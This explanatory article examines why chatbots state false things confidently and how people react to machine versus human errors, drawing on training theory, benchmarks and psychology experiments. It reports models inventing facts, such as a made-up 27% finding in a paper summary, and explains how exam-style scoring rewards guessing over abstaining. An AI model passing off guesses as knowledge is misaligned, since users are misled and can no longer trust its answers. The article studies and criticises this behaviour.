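# Why a chatbot's confident false answers frustrate users: what people expect of machines and what they expect of people

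## What is a chatbot's confabulation, and how is it like a person's bluff?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models (LLMs), which developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next and then train further to answer users. Some of what a chatbot states is false, and its false statements usually sound as confident as its true ones. People also state false things with confidence, and many believe that listeners forgive a person for this more readily than users forgive a machine. Psychologists have tested parts of that belief, with mixed results. Understanding their experiments requires knowing what kind of false statement a chatbot makes and which human failing it most resembles.

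In April 2026 the researcher Sam Illingworth asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to summarise a research paper that Illingworth had written with Kirsten Jack. Claude wrote that the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth (2026) explains in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* that the two researchers had run poetry workshops with a group in Manchester that supports people with mental health needs and a group in Bristol that works with refugees and people seeking asylum, then analysed the participants' poems about environmental change. They never looked at memory, and the 27% figure appears nowhere in the paper. The summary also gave the year as 2019 instead of 2018. Yet it read well, and a precise percentage makes a claim look checked. Illingworth caught the error only from having co-written the paper.

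If a colleague had said the same thing, most listeners would probably look for an explanation. Perhaps the colleague had mixed up two papers, or had read only the title and the first few lines and made up the findings when asked, so as not to look unprepared. The listener might be cross or amused, but would know to ask where the 27% came from and watch the colleague's face. Claude's summary came with no such explanation. It was probably closer to the made-up answer than to the mix-up, though, and researchers understand the reasons fairly well.

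### Why a language model guesses

An LLM writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model uses all the text so far, including the user's question, to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually from among the likelier candidates, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains to life scientists that the model predicts a plausible continuation and does not retrieve a verified fact. It can look facts up only if the developer has attached a search tool. The plausible continuation is very often true because the model has learned from so much true text.

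A chatbot's habit of answering even when it doesn't know comes from training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next token in real text, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve that prediction. *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, a March 2026 post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a sentence that breaks off after "I went out with my friend Mr." Any reader can tell that a surname comes next but not which one, and "Smith" is about the best guess.

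Pretraining penalises a model according to how little probability it gave the token that actually came next. Alexander's conclusion that training rewards right guesses and lets wrong ones go unpunished is therefore slightly off for this stage, as a commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out. The penalty teaches the model to spread its probability across candidates, with a little on Smith and a little less on Jones. The problem arises when the model writes, because it must choose one name, and a name chosen from many weak candidates looks the same on the page as one that had almost all the probability.

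In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech worked out how much error to expect from this. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Their argument goes by way of an easier task. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half of them random errors, and use the model to sort them: whatever it gives a high enough probability counts as valid, and the rest count as errors. Writing valid statements turns out to be harder than sorting them. In a later version in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, state the result as

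error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors, and δ measures one way the model's probabilities can fail to match the text it learned from. Both terms are small for something like a birthday, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and pretraining tends to keep δ low. That leaves the sorting error, and no model can sort true birthdays from false ones if the training text never mentioned them.

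It follows, in a simplified setting, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence it learned from was true. Capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. The findings of a specialised paper from 2018 are more like the rarely mentioned birthdays than the capitals. If Claude had no copy of the paper's text to work from, an invented result is the sort of error this theory predicts.

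After pretraining, developers train the model to be helpful and follow instructions, which ought to teach it to say "I don't know". This works only partly, and Kalai and colleagues blame the benchmarks developers use to compare models. Most are scored like many school exams, with one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. An answer with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing never does worse on average. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it answered nearly every question and more than three-quarters of its answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but the accuracy score gave it no credit for that.

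The team then tried a simple remedy on four models, among them GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged that the two answers disagreed. This reduced wrong answers but also threw out some correct ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have dropped the remedy. The team propose the old idea of taking points off for wrong answers, with the addition that the question should state the penalty. If an error loses *L* points, guessing improves the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*), which is a half for a penalty of one point and three-quarters for a penalty of three. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten who sets zoology exams for undergraduates deducts 0.3 points, which makes the threshold 23%.

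Like the tests, human raters can encourage guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that the people who rate answers during the second stage often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so they may rate a plausible invention above an honest "not sure". Guessing is still avoidable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, points out that a model can always abstain.

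Students who take exams under the same scoring rule also guess, but only sometimes. Alexander used to fill in bubble C on multiple-choice tests but never answered "Thomas Edison" to every question about who invented something, though Alexander estimates it would have been right one time in ten. A twelfth-grade classmate once made up an entire presentation, which was so embarrassing that Alexander still remembers it. Shame keeps most people from guessing as often as the scoring rewards, and nothing in how training scores a model has the same effect. Kalai and colleagues attribute the difference to life after school, where people learn that admitting doubt is useful. They write that language models are always in "test-taking" mode.

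### Lies, bullshit and confabulation

A lie, in the usual sense, is a statement the speaker believes to be false and makes to deceive. For the 27% to be a lie, Claude would have needed a correct account of the paper and a reason to give a different one. Alexander first meant to title the post "Lies, Not Hallucinations" but dropped "Lies" because the model has no better answer to give.

Engineers borrowed the word "hallucination" from psychiatry, where it means perceiving something that is not there. Kalai and colleagues use it for plausible falsehoods produced by a language model, which they say differ fundamentally from the human experience. The word also covers mistakes that have little to do with missing knowledge. When the team asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it wrongly answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials.

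In neurology, confabulation is "honest lying", in which a patient says patently false things without knowing they are false or meaning to deceive. This definition comes from a 2002 handbook chapter by Asaf Gilboa and Morris Moscovitch, quoted by a commenter on Astral Codex Ten. Neurologists see confabulation in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that often follows years of heavy drinking, and after some brain injuries. The same commenter also cites wider uses of the term. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga worked with patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected, and found that the left hemisphere would supply reasons for actions that the right one had started. William Hirstein argued in *Brain Fiction* (2005) that healthy people also confabulate whenever they give some answer instead of admitting that they do not know.

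A chatbot confabulates when it fills a gap in its knowledge with a false statement, with no intent to deceive. Some LLM researchers use the word more narrowly. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a paper on measuring a model's uncertainty, identifies confabulation by answers that change from one try to the next, as they did for Kalai's birthday. The term comes from neurology and fits chatbots well, except that the patient believes the story, and it is disputed whether a model believes anything.

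The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* (1986, republished as a book in 2005) distinguishes bullshit from both lies and honest mistakes. A liar keeps track of the truth in order to lead others away from it, while a bullshitter does not care what is true but pretends to be trying to get it right. Frankfurt thought bullshit was unavoidable whenever circumstances require people to talk about things they know little about. Students answering essay questions are often in this position, and so are chatbots, whether or not "bullshit" is the right word for what they produce.

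Frankfurt also remarked that people tend to tolerate bullshit more than lies, perhaps because they are less inclined to take it as a personal affront. He did not test this observation, and he left the explanation to the reader. John Petrocelli, Haley Silverman and Samantha Shang later tested the observation in *Social Perception and Influence of Lies vs. Bullshit* (2023) and found that people did judge bullshitting less harshly than lying.

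Other work has asked when people bluff. Petrocelli, in *Antecedents of Bullshitting* (2018), asked participants to explain a man's behaviour, though some knew almost nothing about him, and then to report how much they had cared about evidence. They bluffed more when they felt obliged to have an opinion, and less when they expected to answer to somebody who would know better. John Jerrim, Phil Parker and Nikki Shure (2019) used a survey that asked about 40,000 fifteen-year-olds in nine English-speaking countries how well they knew a list of mathematical concepts, three of which, including "declarative fraction", do not exist. The students who claimed to know these three best were also more confident in their abilities generally. A questionnaire cannot separate students who were bluffing from those who sincerely believed they had come across the concepts, and the same difficulty arises with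 a colleague.

Petrocelli's conditions for bluffing nearly always hold for a chatbot, since every question calls for an answer and the person asking usually does not know better. The likeness is in the situation rather than the motive, because a scoring rule takes the place of social pressure. If a confabulation is closer to a bluff than to a lie, Frankfurt's remark suggests that people would react to it fairly mildly. But tolerance of bluffing has limits, and it depends on how often the bluffing happens. Another commenter on Astral Codex Ten observed that people quickly learn not to ask someone who answers every question whether or not they know the answer.

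### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing firm, runs AA-Omniscience, a test of 3,000 factual questions with open answers. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists separate scores for accuracy and "hallucination rate". In November 2026, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported hallucination rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, each at its maximum effort setting. A few weeks earlier, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

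Of the questions that GPT-6.2 Astra failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 59% when it could have declined. This is different from the share of all its answers that are false. If a model got 60 of 100 questions right, a rate of 59% would mean that it answered about 24 of the other 40 wrongly and declined 16. At a rate of 4%, it would answer one or two wrongly and decline about 38. A user of the first model would get a false answer to roughly a quarter of the questions, while a user of the second would often be told "I don't know".

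The rate therefore describes how a model responds to questions beyond its knowledge, not how common those questions are. Judged by accuracy, GPT-6.2 Astra's knowledge is extensive, second only to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The 3,000 test questions are also not a sample of what people ask a chatbot on an ordinary day, so none of these figures is the chance that the next answer will be false.

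Rates range from 4% to 59% among models released in the same season, which suggests that guessing depends heavily on how developers train them, as Kalai and colleagues argue. Rates can also change fast: in September Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Those figures probably came from an earlier version of the test, so the later 59% does not necessarily mean that the rate rose again. The firm's overall index now gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and the avoidance of guessing a weight of 5%, so guessing can lower a model's score. In the example above, a model that guessed at all 40 questions it could not answer, and got four right by luck, would gain 0.4 of a point for accuracy and lose all five points available for avoiding guesses.

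Users do not always get the model with the best figure. Constantin (2026), in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, reported on 19 November that Google had replaced Argon in the Gemini app with a newer model, Gemini 4 Neon. Illingworth finds chatbots much better in daily use than they were in April. They now almost never invent references, and their usual fault is to cite a real source but overstate its contents.

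### Frustration, blame, trust and reliance

People can mean quite different things when they say that a chatbot's false answer bothers them more than a person's, and studies of this claim can measure quite different things too.

Frustration is a feeling, which researchers mostly measure by asking people to rate their annoyance or anger soon after the error, while blame is a judgement about who should have prevented the mistake and who deserves criticism for it. When a colleague makes the mistake, the colleague is the obvious person to blame, but a chatbot's mistake may be blamed on the model, the company that built it, or the user who failed to check. The word used for the mistake may also affect who gets blamed. *Worth Reading* (2026), a post on the ipSpace.net blog, suggests that "hallucination" sounds like something nobody is responsible for, whereas everyone knows who is responsible for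 bullshit.

Trust is a belief that the source will be right, and researchers usually measure it with questionnaires. Reliance is behaviour, how far somebody acts on the source's advice. An experimenter can observe it directly, for instance by asking participants for an estimate, showing them the advice and recording how much they revise the estimate.

These reactions often occur separately. A driver can be furious with a satnav and still follow it at the next junction, or feel only affection for an uncle with a poor sense of direction but never ask him the way again. Illingworth has lost trust in chatbots and now opens the original source behind every number they supply, but still uses them. In an experiment that recorded only whether people kept using the tool, this would count as forgiveness.

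In testable form, the popular claim is that users forgive a person more readily than a chatbot for the same false answer given with the same confidence. "Forgive" might mean that users are less frustrated, that they blame less, or that their trust and reliance recover sooner. Researchers dispute the claim in each of these senses. Some experiments find that people react more harshly to the machine, while others find no difference or the reverse. A result about trust also does not establish whether the claim holds for anger or blame.

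## Does a chatbot's false answer upset people more than a person's?

Few researchers have asked users directly how they experience hallucinations, as *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) points out. The users who have described their experience mostly sound less angry than the popular claim suggests. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people online between December 2024 and January 2025, nearly all of them living in Germany or Switzerland. Five never used LLMs, and the other 187 answered multiple-choice and open questions about ChatGPT. About two-thirds had noticed a hallucination.

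When the researchers asked respondents whether such experiences had affected their trust, 49% said it was unchanged, 20% said it had fallen slightly and 31% said it had fallen sharply. Only 9% described an emotional reaction, such as annoyance, worry about false information or wry amusement.

The 9% is probably too low. The questions the researchers describe were about awareness, trust and habits of use, so feelings were counted only if participants volunteered them. The 31% may be too high, because the questionnaire included an example of a hallucination, and at least two participants seem to have lost trust after reading it. One of them, who had used ChatGPT to summarise a lot of texts, wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust."

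Unchanged trust does not always mean forgiveness. Some people had been sceptical from the start and had little trust to lose. Others matched their trust to the task. One trusted ChatGPT completely when a mistake would not matter, but only 70 to 80% when the answer had to be right. Another said that ChatGPT can make mistakes like a human. Ryser and colleagues did not ask how people feel when a human gives them a false answer, so their survey cannot be used to compare reactions to chatbots and people.

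People respond similarly when they only imagine a chatbot's error. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, participants' comments on a hallucination were mainly about how far to trust the chatbot next time and how to use it differently.

### What annoys people about false answers

App reviews are much angrier, as expected, since people often write them when they are annoyed. For *My AI is Lying to Me*, Massenon, Gambo and colleagues (2025) collected three million reviews of 90 apps with AI features and used keywords to pick out about 20,000 that seemed to concern AI errors. They read 1,000 of these and confirmed 350 as complaints about hallucination. Those 350 reviews averaged 1.8 stars, compared with 3.5 for reviews that mentioned AI features without reporting a hallucination.

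Part of that gap comes from how the researchers chose the 1,000 reviews. They used a formula that ranked reviews higher for negative wording and low star ratings, so a cheerful four-star review that reported an invented fact was less likely to be included. They also estimated that 1.75% of the 20,000 reviews report hallucinations by dividing 350 by 20,000, which assumes that none of the 19,000 unread reviews contained such a complaint.

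The complaints are more informative than the star ratings. Of these, 38% were about plainly wrong facts, such as a travel guide's claim that Paris is the capital of England. Another 25% were about nonsense or irrelevant answers, and 15% were about inventions, including a spice called "solar-salt" in a pasta recipe. Claude's 27% would also count as an invention, but reviews only record the false answers that users catch, and few readers would have known to complain about this one.

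False answers are only one of the things that annoy chatbot users. For *Understanding Users' Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses* (2023), researchers asked 107 people to mark answers that had dissatisfied them in their recent ChatGPT conversations, and collected 511. The participants chose from seven kinds of complaint that the researchers had drawn from 59 earlier papers. These included inaccuracy, answers that missed the point of the request, answers that were too general and refusals to answer. People had started these conversations for their own purposes, but the model, GPT-3.5, is now several generations old.

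Wasted effort is a large part of the annoyance. For *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), Viana, Erickson and colleagues interviewed 36 graduate students at an American university between May and September 2025. Thirty-five of the students used LLMs, and hallucination came up in 35 of the interviews. Thirty-one students described checking answers against other sources, and 22 had stopped using the tool for particular tasks while keeping it for others. One student gave up asking LLMs for research papers because sifting out the fake ones took at least as long as finding real ones. People use chatbots largely to save time, and dealing with false answers uses up some of the time they save.

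Repetition seems to make things worse. One of the students wanted a recipe that used only ingredients already in the kitchen, but the model suggested other ingredients three times in a row. The student admitted to being rude to it at such times. Another student pleaded with the model to stop making the same errors in code, then said that it was not human and had no consciousness.

Students' chat logs contain the same kind of exchange. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) quotes messages such as "thats still wrong", and one from a student who doubted an answer because a friend had scored only 84 out of 100. Such messages were among the strongest signs that a student would not continue with the chatbot. This doesn't prove that frustration made them leave, since being stuck on a hard problem could lead a student both to complain and to leave.

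Users also resent unwarranted confidence. In *Choosing Between an LLM versus Search for Learning* (2024), one student said online forums are useful because people there explain things to one another, whereas ChatGPT will "just confidently give you an answer regardless of correctness". Another worried about relying on ChatGPT alone because "you can never tell if it's wrong or not". If ChatGPT always sounds equally confident, a user who has caught one false answer has to wonder about the others.

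The strongest language comes from customer service, where people usually already have a problem. Zhang, Liang and Wu (2024), in *When chatbots fail*, report that participants felt anger, frustration, betrayal and "passive defeat" when customer service chatbots failed them. Such failures need not involve false statements, and people who have waited a long time on hold know that human customer service can cause most of the same feelings.

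Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested with 599 American adults whether people would rather hear "I don't know" than something false. Each participant read 18 questions on topics such as health, law and finance, and watched an answer to each appear as if an AI system were typing it. The researchers had prepared all the answers. Some were true and some false, and four of the five groups saw two or four refusals among the 18 answers. Participants rated how satisfied they were with each answer and, except for refusals, how accurate they thought it was, both on five-point scales.

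Participants were most satisfied with true answers, less with false ones, and least with refusals. A refusal with no explanation scored about 1.2 out of 5 for satisfaction. Adding a short explanation, such as saying the system had found conflicting information, raised this to 1.9 when refusals were rare but made no clear difference when they were more frequent. Participants preferred false answers to refusals even though they could partly spot the false ones, which they rated on average about 0.8 of a point less accurate than true ones.

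This result is compatible with the one-star reviews, although it seems odd beside them. Nahar and colleagues' participants had not asked the questions themselves and did nothing with the answers, so a false one did them no harm. A reviewer who leaves one star has usually found out that the answer was wrong, perhaps after acting on it. People may resent the discovery and its consequences more than the falsehood itself, whereas a refusal disappoints them immediately. However, the participants' overall ratings of the system were about the same whether it refused often, seldom or never.

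### When a person makes the error

These complaints are all about chatbots, and people complain about colleagues too. To test the popular claim that a chatbot's false answer upsets people more than a person's, researchers need to vary who makes the error and keep everything else the same.

Qin, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *Why human mistakes hurt more?*, did this with 250 participants. Their design crossed the source of the error, a human or an AI, with its severity, low or high. Errors by humans produced stronger negative emotions than errors by AI, and this held for minor and serious errors alike. If "forgive" means "be less upset with", the result is the opposite of the popular claim. (A shorter conference paper, *Blame games* (2025), reports the same finding with the same number of participants, so the two should not count as separate confirmations.)

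The researchers also looked at how much "experience" participants attributed to AI. In research on mind perception, which studies how far people credit others, including objects, with minds, experience means the capacity to feel things such as pain or embarrassment. Its counterpart, agency, is the capacity to think, plan and act. A newborn baby has plenty of experience in this sense but little agency. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), summarizing earlier work, note that people generally credit AI with little capacity for feeling.

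Qin and colleagues found that participants who thought AI less capable of feeling than humans reacted more strongly to the human's error than to the AI's. The difference was smaller among those who credited AI with more feeling. Perceived agency had no significant influence.

One plausible explanation is that people who are angry at someone partly want that person to care about the mistake. A colleague who gives out a wrong figure could have cared enough to check it, and can feel bad afterwards. Something that cannot feel cannot meet that demand, which may be why shouting at a printer is so unsatisfying. The experiment's results fit this explanation but do not establish it.

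*Anger Against the Algorithm?* (Bellger, Brendel and colleagues, 2024) tested how 210 people reacted to an error by a generative AI system that seemed either more or less human. Perceived humanness reduced their anger and frustration. This fits less well with the idea that people are angrier with humans, since one might then expect a human-like machine to make them angrier too. Perhaps seeming human is different from seeming able to feel. The human-like version also seemed more reliable, which may have softened people's reaction.

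Stachowicz and Idzikowska, in *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, measured two specific negative emotions, regret and disappointment. In psychologists' terms, people feel regret when they compare a bad outcome with what would have happened if they had chosen differently ("I should never have listened"), and disappointment when they compare it with what would have happened if the world had turned out differently ("the price should have fallen"). Stachowicz and Idzikowska predicted that bad advice from a human expert would cause more regret, and bad advice from an algorithm more disappointment, because people expect algorithms to be precise.

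The 212 Polish-speaking participants read three short stories and imagined themselves as the main character. In one story, the character wants to buy plane tickets and consults either "an artificial intelligence algorithm that analyzes flight prices" or an expert who does the same, and is told to wait. In one version, the character waits and the price goes up. In another, the character ignores the advice and buys at once, but the price later drops. The other two stories are about buying a winter jacket and investing in shares. After each story, participants rated their regret, their disappointment and their willingness to take the same source's advice again.

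The table shows average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, from participants whose character had followed the advice and regretted it. The last column is the probability of a gap at least this large if the source made no difference. Researchers usually want that probability to be below 0.05 before they call a gap real.

| After following wrong advice | From an algorithm | From an expert | Probability by chance |
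|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 4.10 | 3.96 | 0.15 |
| Disappointment | 3.47 | 3.71 | 0.07 |
| Willingness to take its advice again | 1.86 | 2.04 | 0.19 |

None of the three differences passes the test, and the first two are in the opposite direction from the predictions. People were unhappy about losing money, and it made little difference who had advised them.

The one clear difference between the sources was that, across all versions of the stories, participants were more willing to go back to the expert (3.00) than to the algorithm (2.71). But they also preferred the expert when the character had ignored advice that turned out to be right (3.95 against 3.56), so an error cannot have caused the preference. Studies that measure people's opinion of an adviser only after a mistake can easily confuse an existing preference with an effect of the mistake, and Stachowicz and Idzikowska warn that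 they took no measurement beforehand. Experiments that track reliance over time are needed to test whether an error makes people abandon a machine faster than a person.

The null results on emotion deserve only modest weight. Answers to the questions meant to measure regret correlated poorly with one another, as did those for disappointment, which makes real differences harder to detect. Each group also had only about 55 people. On willingness to take the advice again, the data are compatible with anything from a gap of nearly half a point in the expert's favour to a tenth of a point in the algorithm's. A wrong forecast is also easier to forgive than Claude's false account of a paper, because nobody knows for certain what a plane ticket will cost next week, while the paper's contents were on record.

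None of these researchers ran the most direct test of the popular claim, which would be to give people the same fluent, made-up answer, once from a person and once from a chatbot, and let them find out that it was false. Nahar and colleagues had suitable false answers but attributed all of them to an AI. The interviews, reviews and chat logs provide evidence from real use, but only of chatbots. Stachowicz and Idzikowska compared the two sources but asked participants only to imagine the events.

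### Who gets the blame

The popular claim has its best support in research on blame. A team led by César Hidalgo ran dozens of experiments in which thousands of Americans judged short scenarios, such as an excavator accidentally digging up a grave or a tsunami warning failing to reach a coastal town. Each scenario had two versions, identical except that a human acted in one and a machine in the other. In Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, Hidalgo reports that participants were less forgiving of the machine when the event was an accident, especially if it caused physical harm.

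The team then looked for a rule behind the judgements. For each scenario they had ratings of how morally wrong the action was, how much harm it did and how intentional it seemed. They fitted one statistical model to the judgements of humans and another to the judgements of machines. In simplified form, the two patterns are

wrongness of a machine's action ≈ a + b × harm

wrongness of a person's action ≈ c + d × (harm × intention)

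where *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are constants. For a machine, the judgement depends almost entirely on the damage. For a person, harm and intention multiply, so serious harm counts for much less if the person did not mean it. In Hidalgo's summary, people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes.

Suppose people rate the harm of disturbing a grave with an excavator at 8 out of 10. (The numbers here are invented for illustration.) If the driver didn't know the grave was there, people might rate the intention at 1, and harm times intention is 8. If the driver saw the grave marked on the plan and dug anyway to save time, they might rate the intention at 9, and the product rises to 72. The score for a self-driving excavator hardly changes between the two cases, even if the grave was on its digital map, because the damage is the same. So people judge the driver less harshly than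 the machine for the accident, but may judge the driver more harshly for digging deliberately.

Studies of bias and unethical decisions also found that people judged machines less harshly than humans. Hidalgo (2021) reports that people rated biased humans as slightly more harmful and less moral than biased machines. Bias is not always deliberate, but it is easier to suspect a motive behind a person's bias than a program's. Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Moral Deficiency Effect of Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making*, found weaker moral reactions to unethical decisions when an AI made them than when a human did. They attribute this to people seeing less agency and experience in AI. Agency made no difference in Qin and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because ordinary errors, unlike unethical decisions, often do not involve a choice.

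Hidalgo's participants judged machines more harshly than people for accidents, whereas Qin and colleagues' participants reacted more strongly to a human's error. Both findings can be true, even though most errors are accidents, because Hidalgo's participants judged how wrong an action was, while Qin and colleagues measured negative emotion, and the two need not go together. Physical harm could also explain part of the difference, because it widened the gap in Hidalgo's accidents and most wrong answers do not cause any. Hidalgo's participants were also reading about strangers, so nobody had misled them or wasted their time.

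A bluff falls somewhere between an accident and a deliberate act. In the excavator example, a driver who has not looked at the plan and does not want to admit it might tell the foreman that the ground is clear. As in the accident, the driver has no wish to disturb a grave, but this driver chose not to check and meant to pass off a guess as knowledge. Observers who judge the driver by whether he meant harm will be lenient, while those who judge him by whether he knew he was guessing will not. Petrocelli and colleagues found that people judge bullshitting less harshly than lying, which suggests that a bluff counts as less than fully deliberate. They did not compare it with an honest slip, which most people would presumably judge more gently still.

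One of the students Viana and colleagues interviewed had been advised by an LLM to sterilise laboratory frogs with ethanol, which would have killed them. On Hidalgo's rule, if the student had followed the advice, people would judge the model by the dead frogs. They would judge a labmate less harshly for giving the same advice after honestly confusing two procedures. A labmate who had never sterilised anything and wanted to sound experienced would get less sympathy than the confused one, and perhaps no more than the model.

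If the popular claim is about blame, it should therefore hold best when the harm is serious and the person made an honest mistake. It should hold less well when the person was plainly bluffing, which is the human behaviour most like a chatbot's confabulation. A wrong date in a pub quiz does too little harm for its source to matter much.

This extends Hidalgo's rule to chatbots, which it may not fit because, unlike excavators and tsunami warnings, they hold conversations. "Lie" was among the characteristic words in one group of the complaints that Massenon and colleagues analysed, though some of those reviewers may have meant it figuratively. If others do credit a chatbot with intentions, they may judge its false answers less as a machine's accident and more as a colleague's bluff.

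## Do people lose trust in a machine faster than in a person after the same mistake?

Many people believe that users lose trust in a machine faster than in a person after the same mistake, and they often cite *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey as evidence. One of its examples is a driver who leaves the usual route to avoid traffic and gets to work 20 minutes later than usual. The researchers suggest that most drivers would think little of this if the detour had been their own idea, but that many would hesitate to follow the satnav again if it had chosen the route. They ran five studies to find out whether seeing an algorithm make mistakes is one cause of "algorithm aversion", their term for reluctance to use an algorithm.

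### Betting on a person or a model

In the original study, 361 participants played business school admissions officers. They saw information about real past students, such as test scores, interview quality and work experience, and forecast each student's success as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model that the researchers had built from past students' records made forecasts from the same information.

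The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned after each how far off they had been. Another group watched the model make 15 forecasts, with the same feedback. A third group did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then faced ten more forecasts, which paid a dollar for each one within five percentiles of the truth. Before starting, they had to choose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for all ten.

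Participants who had watched the model make forecasts were much less likely to bet on it than those who had not, even though it was the better forecaster. It missed by 23 percentiles on average, while the participants who forecast alongside it missed by 27. Even those who had seen the model beat them were reluctant to bet on it. Seeing their own forecasts go wrong did not make people noticeably less willing to bet on themselves.

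The result held when the researchers changed how they calculated the bonus and when they changed the task to ranking American states by number of departing airline passengers. People's errors in the airline task were nearly twice as large as the model's. The researchers repeated the airline study with 1,036 participants, because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results, and found the aversion again.

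Most of these studies compared the model with the participant, but the popular claim compares a machine with another person. One study made the second comparison by pairing each of 354 new participants with a person from the original study and showing them exactly what that person had seen. The new participants then bet on either the model or the other person, and again those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it.

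The published test statistics give a rough measure of how much watching the model affected people's bets, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (it determined every bet). The effect was about 0.38 when the alternative was the participant's own forecasts and about 0.23 when it was a stranger's. In the airline task, where the model was far better than the participants, it was only 0.12 in one study and 0.15 in the other. Some of the apparent harshness towards machines is therefore probably people favouring themselves, and people do seem to take some account of how good the machine is.

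In the study with the stranger, participants also rated their confidence in both forecasters from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot). The averages were as follows:

| What participants had watched | Confidence in the model | Confidence in the stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.30 | 3.11 |
| The stranger only | 3.28 | 2.79 |
| The model only | 2.86 | 3.01 |
| Both | 2.87 | 2.97 |

Watching the model lowered confidence in it by 0.44 of a point, and watching the stranger lowered confidence in the stranger by 0.32. With about 90 people in each group, a gap that small could easily be chance. The gap was larger among people who watched both. Their confidence in the model was 0.43 lower than the control group's, but their confidence in the stranger was only 0.14 lower, although the stranger usually made the larger errors. Confidence in the model started slightly higher than confidence in the stranger, but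 that lead disappeared. These ratings modestly support the popular claim that people lose trust in a machine faster than in a person.

People had good reason to think less of the model. Those who had watched neither forecaster expected 53% of its forecasts to land within five percentiles of the truth, and those who had watched only the model still expected 38%. The actual figure was about 18% for the model and about 14% for the stranger, not far above the roughly 10% expected from blind guessing. Participants were wrong to conclude that the stranger was the better choice, but choosing the stranger cost them only about 40 cents on average.

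Their bets also changed more than their confidence did. Across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human, especially if they had watched the model make forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues could not fully explain this. Participants thought the model was better at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently, but that humans were better at learning from their mistakes. Someone who believes this might reasonably give a person the benefit of the doubt, although the stranger's remaining forecasts had already been made and could not improve.

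The model in this research was a formula that made numerical forecasts, not a chatbot. Its errors were inaccurate forecasts rather than false statements in confident prose.

### Before the machine has failed

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that control-group participants in these studies, who had not seen the model perform, chose it more often than they chose the human. People who cite the studies as proof that humans distrust algorithms in general overlook this result. Logg and colleagues also ran six experiments on how people respond to algorithmic advice when they have no evidence of its failures.

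One of these asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph. Everyone then saw the same advice, 163 pounds, and could revise the guess. Half of them read that the figure was the average estimate of participants in an earlier experiment. The other half read that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm simply took the average. (The advice was also excellent, as the person weighed 164 pounds.)

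The researchers measured reliance with a quantity called weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

The weight someone gives to advice is 0 if they ignore it and 1 if they adopt it completely. The average was 0.45 when the advice came from "an algorithm" and 0.30 when it came from other people. At those averages, someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was advised 163 would move to 152 on an algorithm's advice and to 149 on other people's.

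For comparison, *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pools 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. The word "algorithm" in the photograph experiment therefore had roughly the same effect as a favourable description of a human adviser.

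Logg and colleagues found the same preference for algorithmic advice when people forecast the chart positions of songs, and even when they predicted how attractive one stranger would find another. Researchers asked to predict the result of the attraction experiment expected the opposite. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, which again suggests that self-regard matters. Professional forecasters relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

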